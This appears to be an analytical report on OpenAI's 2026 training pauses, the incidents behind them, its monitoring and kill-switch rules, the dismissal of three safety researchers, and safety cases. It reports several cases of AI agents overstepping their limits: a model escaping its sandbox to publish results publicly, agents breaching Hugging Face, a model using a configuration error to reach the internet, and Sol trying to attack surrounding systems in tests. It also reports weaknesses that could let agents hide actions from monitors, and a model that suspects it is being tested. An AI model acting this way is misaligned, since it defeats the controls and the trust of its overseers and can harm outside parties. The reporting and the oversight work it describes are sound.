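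The other pauses are harder to present as planned. In the first, staff had told the long-task model to post its results only to Slack. It spent about an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, then submitted the results to a public project on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission but couldn't undo the disclosure, because other participants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cite the submission, which did no harm and may have helped the project.

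In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters in ways that let them execute code or reach the internet, then reviewed the work piece by piece. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning and said the largest run remained on hold. That run restarted ten days later, and on 1 September OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experiments.

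According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI stressed that its new safety measures were part of a broader tightening as models improved, not simply a reaction to the breach. That is fair for the work on Astra, which wasn't involved in the breach, but less convincing for the two-week pause, because OpenAI later wrote that it had stopped the training after the incident to harden its systems.

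The breach also exposed a weakness in rules that focus on launches. OpenAI had mainly monitored its main training runs and the models staff were using internally, not every test or run in which a model used tools. When it later replayed the incident, it concluded that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the breach. If so, those products were better protected than OpenAI's own research clusters. The Framework requires protection against a misaligned model at the High level in cybersecurity, but only before large-scale internal deployment, and a test may not count as deployment.

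OpenAI made repairs in August, but in September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company paused again. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported. The agents found previously unknown software flaws. Some of these let agents move between systems and reach the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI said it had found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors, so its monitoring seems to have worked.

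On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

The shelved release is the least well documented of the six. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI had promised after the flattery episode that a finding about behaviour could block a launch, and if the report is right, this one did. OpenAI went ahead with other models in the family, publishing a safety report for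 GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October and including GPT-6.1 Sol, but not Astra, in its list of latest models in early November.

Three of the stops followed something a model had done, two followed tests, and the hold on the largest run followed both. The tests worked best where OpenAI had decided beforehand what to measure. It had thresholds for how well a model can hack, but in the summer it had nothing as precise for judging whether a model would leave its sandbox to finish a task.

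### Who pulled the brake

OpenAI writes that "we" paused, concluded or restarted. Senior leaders almost certainly approved the big pauses, because the Framework gives the chief executive the final decision and halting a large training run leaves many expensive chips idle or doing other work. The speed of the Astra decision also suggests that a small group made it. The Framework has a fast track for urgent cases, but OpenAI doesn't say whether it used that process.

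Staff supplied the reasons for the pauses. OpenAI stopped Astra because of evaluators' scores, and employees' limited use of the long-task model revealed failures that earlier tests had missed. The pauses seem to have followed the same pattern as OpenAI's products, in which staff start the work and leaders decide how far to back it.

One new rule goes further by giving staff the power to stop some work themselves. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An engineer who isn't sure must therefore stop the run, whereas testers who were uneasy about the flattering GPT-4o could not stop its launch. The rule applies to training and tests in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools, and to all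 use of Astra with tools, but it doesn't cover launches.

The rule was also slow at first. OpenAI aimed to raise the alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and the teams then had another 30, so an agent might have had an hour, about as long as the long-task model had needed to escape. In November OpenAI described a much faster arrangement, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). OpenAI now trains its frontier models without an internet connection and automatically stops the work if monitors detect that a model has got online. Staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. Nine days earlier, the company had introduced Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads.

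OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power used by the monitored work, and says the new security standards have caused "great cost and delays" to its research. Brockman's memo of 3 December makes time-discounted revenue the company's main measure, and that figure falls whenever a launch is delayed, whatever the reason. Leaders who approved delays in August may find the next one harder to defend to staff and investors.

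### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Around 1 October, the week training resumed, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. All three worked on safety or making models follow human intentions, and two had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

OpenAI said it fired the three safety researchers because they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". In a note reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said an investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the three had described. They denied that the firings had anything to do with raising safety concerns and said the company had never dismissed anyone for that. They gave no details and said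 they generally keep employment matters private.

The researchers give a different account. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during its investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him orally, not in writing, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property, and the three researchers' joint letter says he removed sensitive details before passing material on, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

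Outsiders can't settle this from the published evidence. METR had seen internal records of a serious security failure, so OpenAI had good reason to be strict about what its staff passed on. If it has proof of a leak, it may also have legal reasons for keeping quiet. But a company that wanted to discourage awkward researchers could give the same explanation. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* recounts a precedent from April 2024, when OpenAI reportedly dismissed two members of the superalignment team, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information.

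The effect on the remaining staff may be the same whoever is right. Wang warned them that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside groups "could be next, without being told why". A researcher who doesn't know what her colleagues did wrong can't tell which conversations with METR are safe, so the cautious response is to have fewer. OpenAI could reduce that fear by publishing its rule on what staff may share with evaluators, without discussing the three cases. The note does include a promise that the company will be "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes.

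The three used the formal channels only after losing their jobs. They addressed their letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee and the Safety Advisory Group, among others, and asked OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers and to preserve the ability to monitor its models. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations. They could also make their complaint public within days because OpenAI had loosened its exit terms after the scandal of May 2024. METR and Redwood still published their critical review three weeks later, although they had done the work before the dismissals.

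### Making the case before training starts

In September 2026 OpenAI also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British offshore oil operators have had to write one for each installation since the 1990s, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform led to 167 deaths. A regulator must accept it before the installation can operate.

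A safety case requires the people who want to start a training run to show first that it is safe, whereas under a threshold, work continues until testers show that a model has become dangerous. Brundage had accused OpenAI of putting the burden of proof on those who doubted a release, and a strict safety case would shift it to those who want to go ahead.

OpenAI's recent measures show what a case for one training run might contain. The main claim would be that the model can't cause serious harm outside the company during the run. Three narrower claims could support it: the model has no route to the internet, monitors will notice if it finds one, and staff can stop it before it does much harm. The evidence would be the results of agents trying to escape for the first claim, the share of planted attempts that the monitors catch for the second, and timed drills for the third. September's configuration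 error would have disproved the first claim, leaving only the other two to support the main one.

OpenAI's announcement of 1 September already makes this kind of case for releasing Astra, covering both malicious users and the model's own behaviour. In a set of attempts to trick the models into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests and Sol refused 59 per cent. When staff tempted the models to attack surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard task, Sol, without its production safeguards, tried in 56 per cent of tests and Astra never did.

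About one attempt in 12 still got past Astra's refusals. The other layers of protection have to catch those, but OpenAI gives no figure for how many get through all the layers and no limit that would have stopped the release. AI Lab Watch's complaint that the Framework sets no level of assurance also applies to this argument. Astra's perfect score in the second half is less reassuring because the model often suspects it is being tested.

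A safety case also needs someone other than its author to accept or reject it. Altman promised on 12 September to give outside evaluators more access, and on 9 October OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with them. If the contracts let evaluators comment on a safety case but not reject it, the chief executive will still make the decision.
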